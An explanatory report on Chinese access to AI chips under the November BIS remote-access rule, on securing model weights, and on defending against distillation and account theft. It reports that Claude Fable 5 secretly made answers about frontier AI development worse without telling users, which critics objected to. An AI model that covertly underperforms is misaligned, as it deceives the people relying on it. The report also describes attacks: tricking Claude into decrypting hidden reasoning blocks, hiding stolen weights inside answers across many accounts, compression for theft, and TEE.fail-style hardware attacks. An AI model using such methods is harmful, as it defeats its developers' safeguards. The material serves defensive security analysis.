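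Chinese companies have rented chips on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking similar leases. Such leasing is commercial conduct, and before November it could be lawful even when the chips were banned from China.

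In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. If Moonshot bought the servers, it may have broken the existing controls, but renting them might have been legal. Moonshot didn't comment. No source told CNBC that the later European talks had produced a deal. Two sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the European chips to answer users' requests, and a third said it was also interested in using them for training.

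### The rule of 19 November

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted this kind of renting. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries on a US restricted list, including North Korea.

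BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that adds up the speed of all the chips available to the customer. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Moonshot's proposed cluster would far exceed the threshold, while a research group that rents a few dozen processors is nowhere near it.

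The rule closes several ways round the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres and counts access through an intermediary. Chips installed before the rule can also need authorisation if a data centre starts using them for a Chinese customer. Suppliers must ask who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

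Buying a finished AI service instead of raw computing doesn't necessarily avoid the rule either. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt.

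Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so Chinese companies might keep some of their capacity. The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed that bill in January, but the Senate hadn't voted on it when BIS issued the rule.

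The prospect of a ban seems to have made renting chips more expensive for Moonshot even before the rule. Infobae reports a proposal that the company pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because cloud operators and their lenders wanted protection in case Washington later banned remote access. A European supplier would now need a licence to provide Moonshot with 8,000 Blackwell chips. If BIS refused, Moonshot might have to serve its users on chips it could otherwise use for training. But the rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to see an effect on the company's models.

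### Does closing a lawful route encourage theft?

If Chinese companies can't rent chips, they may have more motive to steal access to them. Earlier restrictions did push demand elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia more than halved its list of authorised buyers in Asia, which encouraged more Chinese groups to lease. Nvidia then reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, which made leases harder to get too.

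| Route to computing power | Position in early December 2026 | Reported demand or price |
|---|---|---|
| Banned Nvidia chips, smuggled into China | Illegal under US rules | A B300 rack sold for $2.8 million, against about $600,000 elsewhere |
| Nvidia gaming and workstation cards | Sales of compliant cards continue | Over 1 million bought this year |
| Overseas rental above the threshold | Licence needed, with 90 days for existing providers | Tencent's lease covers 100,000 processors |
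| Hijacked cloud accounts | Illegal | No public case involving a Chinese AI company |

Chinese companies have responded to shortages by leasing chips, buying weaker ones and paying black-market prices for smuggled ones. None has publicly been caught training models on hijacked cloud accounts. Such accounts would be poorly suited to training a large model, which needs thousands of closely connected processors for weeks, because a victim may notice the bill and shut down the machines within hours. Smuggled hardware is expensive, but the buyer can keep using it.

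The argument is stronger for access to American models. A lab collecting Claude's answers can switch to another key when one stops working, so even brief access to each account is useful. A lab with fewer chips might want more accounts, though it would also have less computing power to train on the answers.

The new rule probably changes very little for state hackers. They can do much of their work on far fewer than 750 H100s, and UNC6508's suspected use of victims' processors came before the rule. If chip shortages do lead to theft, American restrictions are only part of the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Washington allowed sales of H200 chips to China, but Chinese authorities blocked them at the border to protect domestic chipmakers.

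Prices for stolen accounts may give an early sign after the February deadline, but they will be hard to interpret because they had already more than doubled by September, two months before the rule took effect. Better evidence would be a rise in hijackings that target large groups of connected processors, followed by signs that a Chinese lab had used the processors.

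## Protecting model weights in the cloud

A provider can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights the way it can cancel a stolen key, so it has to stop the copy from leaving its systems. No developer has shown that it could protect the weights of a commercially available model from a leading government that made stealing them a priority. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were not yet enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

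Developers can still make stealing model weights slow and risky. If the theft takes six months, the model may not be worth much by the end.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skills and existing access, then set a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
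|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; tests by outside hackers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few copies, restricted ways of using them, approval by two people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
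| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, except for models in production |

A routine operation here means one that a top state can run more than 100 times a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The security level (SL) a developer needs therefore depends on which government wants the model and how badly. An AI company needs SL4 against a Chinese group that targets it along with dozens of other organizations, but it would need SL5 if China's leaders had made its model a priority. A North Korean operative hired under a false identity is an insider, so defending against him requires SL3. Defending against North Korea's best hacking groups probably requires SL4.

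RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not as a standard that a company can certify against. A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. For example, if a researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, the guards at the data centre don't protect that copy.

### What developers say they meet

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is different from RAND's SL3, though the two have similar aims. Anthropic designed its controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

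Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company kept the ASL-3 measures for its models and now also requires protection against insiders. The company names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, but this doesn't mean Anthropic meets it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report of that month, says that concern about hacking also influenced what Anthropic wrote about weight security. The commentary points out that Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for offensive cyber ability. A model could therefore become much better at hacking, and so more attractive to a spy agency, without the policy requiring Anthropic to guard it better.

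The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND security levels for particular dangerous abilities, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. This was also a goal and did not describe the security of Google's data centres. Some other developers have made no public commitment.

Recent security reviews found Anthropic's models vulnerable to state-backed hackers. This is unsurprising because Anthropic had never said that its ASL-3 controls would stop a state.

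### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights. At SL2, researchers may still make their own copies, but the developer must either block copies that break its security rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the developer stores the weights in a few managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. This eliminates forgotten copies on test servers, but the processors that run the model for customers still hold copies.

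Encryption at rest scrambles the weights file while it is in storage. Someone who steals the disk gets nothing useful without the key, so RAND recommends that developers keep their keys in a dedicated management system. But the serving machine has to fetch the key and decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that machine can wait and copy the decrypted weights.

Requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights stops a single bribed or impersonated employee from taking them, but not two employees working together. RAND also warns that the rule fails if people can bypass it, for example through a setting that lets an engineer push a change without the second approval.

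Developers can also restrict what authorized people can do with the weights. Most staff need to use them without reading them, so RAND's SL3 gives them narrow software interfaces, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. These interfaces are hard to design safely, because even one that returns a single weight per request could be run a trillion times to copy the model. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying how they work need full access to the weights, so researchers have to give them up or use them in a sealed room. RAND suggests limiting direct access in such rooms to 50 people and the power to make copies to 20. Its experts disagreed about these numbers, with some insisting on the low tens and others seeing no need for such cuts.

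Monitoring is meant to catch intruders who get past these defenses. An AI server is easier to monitor than a university network because it does one job and sends out answers in a predictable format. But Brown and colleagues point out that its workload varies so much from minute to minute that an intruder's activity could look like a normal rise in demand. RAND also suggests leaving fake weights on a poorly protected server, so that anyone who opens them sets off an alarm, though many of its experts doubted that this works.

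The machines might be compromised before they arrive. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers test a sample of AI processors before accepting them, to check that they refuse unsigned software and block the host computer from accessing their memory. They also recommend X-raying critical parts. Sampling should reveal a fault that affects a whole batch, but it could easily miss one altered machine. A backdoor built into the chip at the factory could bypass every other protection.

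Site security keeps out people who would plug a device into the machines. RAND's SL3 calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between the street and the machines. The SL5 draft calls for windowless rooms shielded against radio signals, with two authorised people present at all times. These measures do not stop remote hacking, and they offer little protection from a government that can order the guards to open the door.

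### How an egress limit slows a thief

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the system that holds the weights. It works because models are very large and their answers are small. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it out in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

The limit on outbound bandwidth should be in the hardware, for example a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder may be able to change a software setting. In 2025, Anthropic described its own egress controls as preliminary.

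A limit on data transfer only has to delay a thief until the model is no longer worth stealing. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models. If so, a thief who needed 185 days to copy a leading model could have downloaded an equally good one for free before the copy was finished.

Compression weakens this defence. Brown and colleagues report shrinking weights 16 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the 185 days to under 12. Their figure is slightly high, because they went from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a reduction of about 14 times. At that ratio, the theft would take 13 days.

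| Version of a trillion-weight model | Bits per weight | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Ordinary compressed version | 4 | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 46 days |
| Exactly 16 times smaller | 1 | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Brown and colleagues' main result | 1.15 | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
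| Their most extreme estimate | 0.1 | 12.5 GB | under 2 minutes | 1.2 days |

The choice of baseline also affects how alarming the result is. RAND had already told developers to assume that a thief would take a 4-bit version of the model, because such versions work fairly well. For a security team that followed this advice, the new method cuts the theft time from 46 days to 13, which is a serious reduction but much smaller than 16-fold.

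### Does extreme compression work on large models?

Ordinary compression has to produce a model that still runs quickly. Brown and colleagues realised that a thief's compressed copy doesn't have to run quickly, because the thief can repair the model after the theft. Their method replaces groups of weights with the closest match from a short shared list, then restores some of the lost quality through further training.

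They tested it on two small open-weight models from Alibaba. The first has 1.5 billion weights and originally scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. It scored 54.9% after being compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and repaired.

The second model, with 7 billion weights, did much worse. It fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, losing nearly half its advantage over guessing. It also got far less repair training, 50 million tokens instead of 1 billion, so the cause could be either that or a better model having more to lose. At 3 bits per weight it scored 65.5%, but a trillion-weight model compressed to that level would take 35 days to steal at 1 megabit per second.

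The paper argues that larger models should be easier to compress, because the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model stayed numerically close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight. The researchers didn't test how well that model answered questions, so the claim of 160-fold compression is only a reason to investigate further. Security teams should plan for a 14-fold reduction, because a thief can spend more on repairing a compressed model than these researchers did, but that figure is not a measurement of how far Claude or GPT could be compressed.

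Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. In the first, they trained a model so that its weights had fewer patterns for compression to exploit. This made compression only 3% to 10% harder, which would add about a day to a 13-day theft.

The second defence keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same but pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can partly undo this by converting each piece to a standard form. The researchers did so for one layer of a model and got it working again with little training. Rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may still delay a thief.

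The third is a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where the developer installed that copy. Adding it to a layer takes about a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after training the model further. They consider this the most promising of the three, although they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. If a stolen model turned up on the internet, the developer could use the watermark to identify which data centre had leaked it, but the watermark doesn't prevent theft. The developer also couldn't check the watermark if an intelligence service kept its copy secret.

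### Why public services need looser limits

RAND suggests that at SL4, the data leaving a protected site in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that averages roughly 25 kilobits per second. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, so the site could serve only about 9,000 people, while a popular service has millions of users. Compressing the text would help, but giving each user one picture a day would increase the traffic about fifty-fold.

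RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave a system. Some thought them extremely useful and no great burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A strict limit makes sense for a research cluster that sends out very little data, but a public service needs so much outgoing capacity that a limit high enough for its customers might also let a thief extract the weights.

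The thief would still have to disguise the traffic, since a provider can block any data that doesn't look like an answer. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who controls 200,000 accounts and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to them. Stealing an uncompressed model of 1.8 trillion weights would take about 16 years if each account received only text, but less than four months if each also received one picture a day.

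*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether outgoing answers are ones the model would have produced. The check is meant to make covert theft of the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. It would be most useful for text, where the provider can rerun the request and compare the answers.

### Confidential computing

Egress limits are designed for cases where an intruder has already reached the readable weights. Confidential computing is meant to keep intruders from reaching them, even on someone else's machine.

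The developer sends the cloud machine an encrypted copy of the model. When the machine starts, its processor records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called attestation. The developer's own key server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, the server releases the key to the weights, and the processors decrypt them inside a protected area that the cloud company's staff and software can't read.

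This should stop a dishonest administrator at the cloud company, or a hacker who has taken over the software that manages its machines. It doesn't stop someone who finds a flaw in the approved software, because attestation proves which program is running, not that it is safe.

The protection is also less complete than "encrypted while in use" suggests. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's system encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where the hardware controls who may read them. Encrypting them there would slow the model down too much, because it uses them to produce every word. Anyone who could read the memory chips directly would therefore get usable weights.

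Jain and colleagues cite estimates that confidential computing makes answers roughly 10% to 20% slower, which is one reason many providers don't use it. Coverage is also limited, since Nvidia's newest system protects a full rack of processors but not the network between racks. If a model is spread across many machines, one machine without the feature breaks the model's protection.

### Attacks on the hardware

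In late 2025, academic researchers defeated parts of this protection with cheap equipment. The Battering RAM attack got round Intel's and AMD's confidential computing with a device costing less than $50, placed between a server's main processor and its memory. A few weeks later, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, which worked on newer memory with equipment costing under $1,000.

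TEE.fail is the more worrying of the two for AI developers because it extracted the secret keys that processors use for attestation. With one of those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the developer's server might then send it the key that decrypts the weights. The paper also shows that the attack undermines Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies partly on the main processor.

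Both attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues say the same about commercial AI processors in general. A developer who rents machines therefore still has to trust whoever can open the server cabinet. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing that withstands physical attacks, so products now on sale don't fully meet it.

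Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Thiergart also led the SL5 draft, so the two documents aren't independent, but the attacks of 2025 support the warning.

In 2026 Jain and colleagues repeated another kind of attack, on GPUs running standard software. They copied the contents of a GPU's memory through spare capacity in its connection to the rest of the machine. They then worked out how the pieces fitted together and could rebuild parts of a model as large as 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. This was easy partly because standard software stores a model's weights in long, orderly blocks.

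CloakLM, their proposed defence, breaks up those blocks. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters the weights around the GPU's memory, and fills the spare capacity with meaningless traffic. With these changes, copying 48 gigabytes took over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. More importantly, the researchers couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes in the time that had been enough to reassemble 11 gigabytes without the defence.

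In tests, the software did not slow the model's answers as long as it reshuffled the memory only occasionally. Starting a model took longer, by about 9 seconds for one with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion, the largest tested. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would take about 20 minutes longer to start, or less if its processors could load their shares of the weights at the same time.

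CloakLM is a useful addition for developers who rent hardware, but it is weak protection against a state. It assumes that the operating system and serving software are secure, and a hacker who controls them can look up where each piece of the weights is. The weights are also scrambled, not encrypted. The researchers stopped trying to reassemble them after eight hours, but an intelligence agency could copy the scrambled weights and work on them for months.

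### Every new site is another place to steal from

A developer can keep a research model in one building, but to sell it, the developer puts copies at many sites, sometimes in other countries. If each site had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year, 20 sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft. The real figures are unknown, and the risks aren't independent, because the sites usually run the same software and a single flaw could expose all of them at once.

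More sites also weaken egress limits. Suppose each of 20 sites can send out 1 megabit per second. A hacker who got into all of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and finish in about nine days instead of 185. With the compression that Brown and colleagues achieved, the theft would take about 16 hours. A developer therefore has to set one limit for all copies of a model combined, even if different companies run the sites.

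RAND suspected in 2024 that developers couldn't meet SL4 with a standard cloud service, though they might with a specially built one. Some of its SL3 measures also conflict with selling models through the cloud. One bars third-party services from having access to the weights, which, read literally, would rule out selling a model through Amazon's Bedrock. Another allows suppliers to have such access if their security matches the developer's, so RAND may not have meant to rule out such sales. The large cloud companies may well guard their buildings better than a young AI company could, but the developer has to trust them about much of that security.

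RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power within its borders. A developer can avoid opening a cloud region in such a country, but it has less control over a customer who runs a licensed copy there.

These defences protect small and fine-tuned models least. A 1-gigabyte adapter would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second limit in a little over two hours. For a hospital or bank that has trained an adapter on its own data, encryption and tight access control are much more useful than an egress limit. Stolen passwords and careless account settings are also more likely to expose the adapter than a device hidden in a server.

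### Can anyone reach SL5?

In 2024 RAND said SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The people it interviewed disagreed widely about what would stop a state. At one extreme, some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while at the other, some said no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. Several of RAND's experts said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so public evidence can't easily settle the disagreement.

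Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful. They work for a task force that wants leading labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In their draft, they thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, so the labs are at least taking the idea seriously. The draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as new buildings and more secure chips. That is sensible, because a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late to influence the design of its processors.

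But the draft doesn't explain how to protect a model that is sold to the public. Its SL5 network has no connection to the internet, so it can't serve outside customers. The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Such a lab could conceivably reach SL5 by 2029. Nobody has a comparable plan for a model that customers can use over the internet.

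Several problems remain unsolved even for models used only internally. Private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether their vetting can ever be good enough. No one knows how to reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, which could make the model act against its owners.

These restrictions would hinder research considerably. Staff couldn't write and run code interactively inside the areas that hold the weights. Someone would have to test and sign every program first, so an idea that a researcher can now try in an afternoon might take days. Training one model across several distant sites might become impossible, because the sites would have to exchange more data than the egress limits allow. The draft tentatively suggests carrying updates between buildings once a day on encrypted drives. To reduce the burden, it would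 let AI systems run many experiments in a less restricted part of the network, away from the weights.

Protecting research methods as well would slow people down even more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method. A lab would therefore have to put most of its researchers in the same secure area as the weights and limit what they told each other. Labs competing to release the next model a few weeks before their rivals are unlikely to accept this unless a government requires it of all of them.

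A provider could protect a commercial model by keeping its weights in a sealed device that can only accept requests and return answers. Banks already use similar devices to guard encryption keys. RAND recommended developing one for AI, and Gekker and colleagues list it among their priorities. The hard part is making it large and fast enough, since a bank's device holds a few small keys and this one would have to hold terabytes and run a leading model. The device would not prevent distillation, because customers would still receive the model's answers.

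The best test of any claim to have reached SL5 would be to let a government hacking team attack a working site with its classified tools for a year or more. The team's failure would be much better evidence than a list of controls, though the public might never hear the result.

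## Protecting accounts, interfaces and staff access

A limit on outgoing data does not stop distillers, because they take only the answers that the provider chooses to send. It also does not stop someone who has stolen a customer's key or been hired under a false identity. Most of the documented cases involve routes like these. Defending against them costs much less than rebuilding a data centre, but it affects far more honest people, because a provider has to screen every customer to find a few distillers.

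### Spotting a distiller

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other. To detect suspicious use, the agencies suggest looking for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and accounts with as much traffic as a large enterprise. One person rarely uses a chatbot subscription day and night, but a team sharing it might.

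Identity checks at sign-up can stop some distillers before they gain access. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. But these checks do little against a lab that buys an old account or a stolen key, because a real customer has already passed them.

Providers therefore also look for links between accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Once a provider has linked a group of accounts, it can ban them all together. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign was already very large.

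Legitimate resellers make it harder to link requests to customers. CNAS explains that aggregators such as OpenRouter can send requests under their own credentials, so the provider can't see which customer made them. OpenRouter has records that would identify the customer but isn't obliged to share them. A provider also can't ban OpenRouter without cutting off its honest users. OpenRouter offers a setting that uses only models whose developers permit distillation, but customers have to turn it on.

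### Locking up the reasoning

Many providers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning or show only a summary. Claude's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the block by editing the earlier conversation.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix. The API now returns an error unless each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. This check applies to every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

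Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. This is reasonable, but it makes older accounts more valuable to a distiller, who can still use them to edit conversations with Opus 5.5. On some models Anthropic has also tied each block to the account that created it, so a distiller who loses an account can't simply continue the saved transcripts on another.

Honest developers edit conversations too, for example to shorten them or add a tool halfway through. They now have to either change their software or let the API drop the reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic's own tool for shortening conversations should cover the most common case.

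Anthropic reports that its defences cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, which suggests that they work well. But even 1% of Alibaba's exchanges from May to July would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to greatly improve a Qwen model with R1's answers. The comparison isn't exact, since exchanges without the reasoning teach a student model less. Outside researchers could test the new defences well by posing as distillers with and without them, then training the same small model separately on each set of data.

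### Altered answers

Google uses real-time defences intended to make a student model perform worse, according to TechInformed. A provider could do this by leaving out steps of an explanation while keeping the final answer correct. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) tests a more mathematical version, which favours words that are likely enough to make sense but would make a student worse if it learned from them. Students trained on the resulting reasoning did much worse at mathematics problems, though the teacher model also lost accuracy as the researchers strengthened the alteration.

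Altered answers have to be subtle enough to pass the Chinese labs' tests for tampering and still do damage, because labs that detect an alteration can discard the answers and switch accounts. The advantage over a ban is that a distiller who doesn't notice the alteration may waste a training run.

The harm to honest customers depends heavily on how rare distillers are. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 95 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers. More than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers, who might be using the altered answers in hospital software. Waiting for several independent signs before acting would reduce these mistakes but let more distillers through.

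In June, Anthropic faced strong objections to a hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5. At release, when Anthropic flagged a request for hacking, biology or distillation, it visibly switched to a weaker model. But for requests about developing frontier language models, it made Claude less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse.

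*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also objected that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry, so the restriction would probably catch more people than Anthropic intended. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to questions about designing AI chips.

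Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard takes time because people can probe it and it has to be robust, whereas Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. This is a serious argument for secrecy, and it also applies to distillation, though the hidden restriction was not Fable's distillation safeguard.

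Visible blocks can also cost legitimate customers money. Anthropic charges for requests that its distillation classifier blocks before Claude has answered, to make attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It says false positives are rarest for distillation and the two other kinds of blocked request it charges for in this way, but a wrongly flagged customer still pays for a refusal. It would be fairer to alter answers only for accounts with strong evidence of fraud, such as a payment card shared with banned accounts, and to tell everyone else when a safeguard has affected their request.

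A watermark changes the model's output much less. The provider slightly favours certain words according to a secret pattern that readers don't notice. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues showed that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. With access to the student's weights, they could detect these traces with high confidence even if only 5% of its training text was watermarked. This test suits the Chinese case because most of the accused labs publish their weights.

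A careful lab could still remove the evidence. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) eliminated inherited watermarks through targeted paraphrasing of the training text, or by counteracting the watermark pattern as the student model generated its answers. Watermarks also don't prevent copying. They would mainly serve as evidence that outsiders could check before the government punished a company.

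### Sharing signals between rivals

Providers can recognise a campaign that a distiller has split between them if they share information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. CNAS thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could organise wider sharing. As of June, its members did not include xAI, whose Grok models the advisory also lists as targets.

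CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from prompts, so that they can recognise the same campaign without showing each other what customers wrote. Distillers vary their wording, and changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash, so the companies would need hashes that are similar for similar prompts. These hashes also reveal more about the text.

Antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act slow information sharing between AI providers in the United States. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, though the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not be a problem, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. It is unclear whether the exemption covers information about distillers, because they abuse a commercial service and don't need malware or a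 break-in. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but whether that allows sharing across the industry is unsettled.

CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share warning signs such as network addresses, account details and hashed prompts, while excluding personal information about legitimate users. This would address much of the privacy concern, but sharing could still harm competition. If the few companies that sell the best models all ban the same customers, one mistake could shut a start-up out of the market. The companies could reduce that risk by sharing evidence but deciding separately whom to ban, and by letting banned customers appeal.

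Many organisations with confidential records chose Bedrock partly because AWS doesn't share their prompts and answers with the models' developers, so AWS can't easily start sharing them to help catch distillers.

Better defences also push distillers to other providers, as their apparent switch to Gemini suggests, and stricter identity checks make stolen accounts more attractive. Defenders respond that each move takes distillers time and money. According to Axios, Kratsios argued in April that models built through distillation may not hold up as detection improves.

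### Fine-tuned models in a customer's own account

A hospital or bank that keeps a fine-tuned model in its own cloud account can't rely on Anthropic or Google to notice a thief. Its best protection starts with short-lived credentials. Unlike ordinary keys, these expire automatically, often within an hour, and the program requests new ones. A thief who finds one in published code a week later can't use it. Short-lived credentials are much less useful against an intruder who controls the machine that requests them or who has created an extra account.

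The organisation should also separate permission to use a model from permission to read its weights file. A website that sends questions to the model doesn't need access to the weights, and neither do most developers. Bedrock provides much of this separation because AWS holds the finished model, but the customer still has to protect its training data.

Spending alerts often catch LLMjacking too late, so customers also need hard limits on requests and processors, though these may interrupt a legitimate service on a busy day. Customers can also turn off unused AI services and set an alert for anyone turning them on, which would have exposed several of the reported cases.

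Ticong advises research organisations to trace any sudden GPU use, new server or jump in costs to an approved project and a named user. Hospitals and universities use so much computing for research that an intruder's model is easy to overlook. After finding one, the security team should cancel active sessions and replace exposed credentials before deleting anything. Changing a password doesn't remove the servers, scheduled jobs, administrator changes or email rules that the intruder set up.

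Without logs of who read each model file, an organisation may never learn after a break-in whether the intruder copied its model. Cloud storage services often don't keep these logs unless the customer turns them on and pays for them. The organisation should store them where an intruder with an administrator's password can't delete them, and keep them for longer than a few months, since UNC6508 stayed in some networks for over a year.

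| Documented intrusion | What would probably have exposed or stopped it | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder used an exposed GitHub token and asked for more processors | A short-lived token; an alert on the request | A thief who acts before the token expires |
| Thief made over 500,000 AI calls in under eight hours | A hard limit on requests | Smaller thefts that stay below the limit |
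| Open-weight model run in victims' clouds | A check that every processor has a known owner | A small model in a busy research account |
| UNC6508 forwarded a medical university's email | A review of forwarding rules and administrator logins | Theft of passwords typed into the infected login page |
| MURKY PANDA entered customers' clouds through a software supplier | Narrow permissions for the supplier's application | Misuse of access that the application really needs |
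| Extortionists took a healthcare organisation's models | Logs and alerts for copying model files | Unknown, because the method of entry isn't public |

UNC6508 stole email in the best-documented espionage campaign that included AI among its targets. The controls on model storage wouldn't have exposed that theft, so an organisation that guarded its weights file but ignored its mail system would have missed the campaign.

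### Hiring and laptops

A North Korean applicant who uses a real American's identity can pass a criminal-record check, because the record belongs to the real person. An employer needs to compare the applicant's face with an identity document, preferably in the same room. In January 2025 the FBI advised companies to do as much of their hiring and onboarding as possible in person. Handing over laptops at an office would also have made the known scheme harder, since it relied on employers posting them to hosts' homes. Screening applicants by nationality would have missed these workers and been unfair to many others.

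A managed laptop, which the employer controls and monitors, can block unapproved software and record what people plug into it. Blocking remote-desktop programs isn't enough, because the hosts' remote-control devices can register as ordinary equipment. Employers would do better to watch for unfamiliar hardware and for employees who share a bank account or home address.

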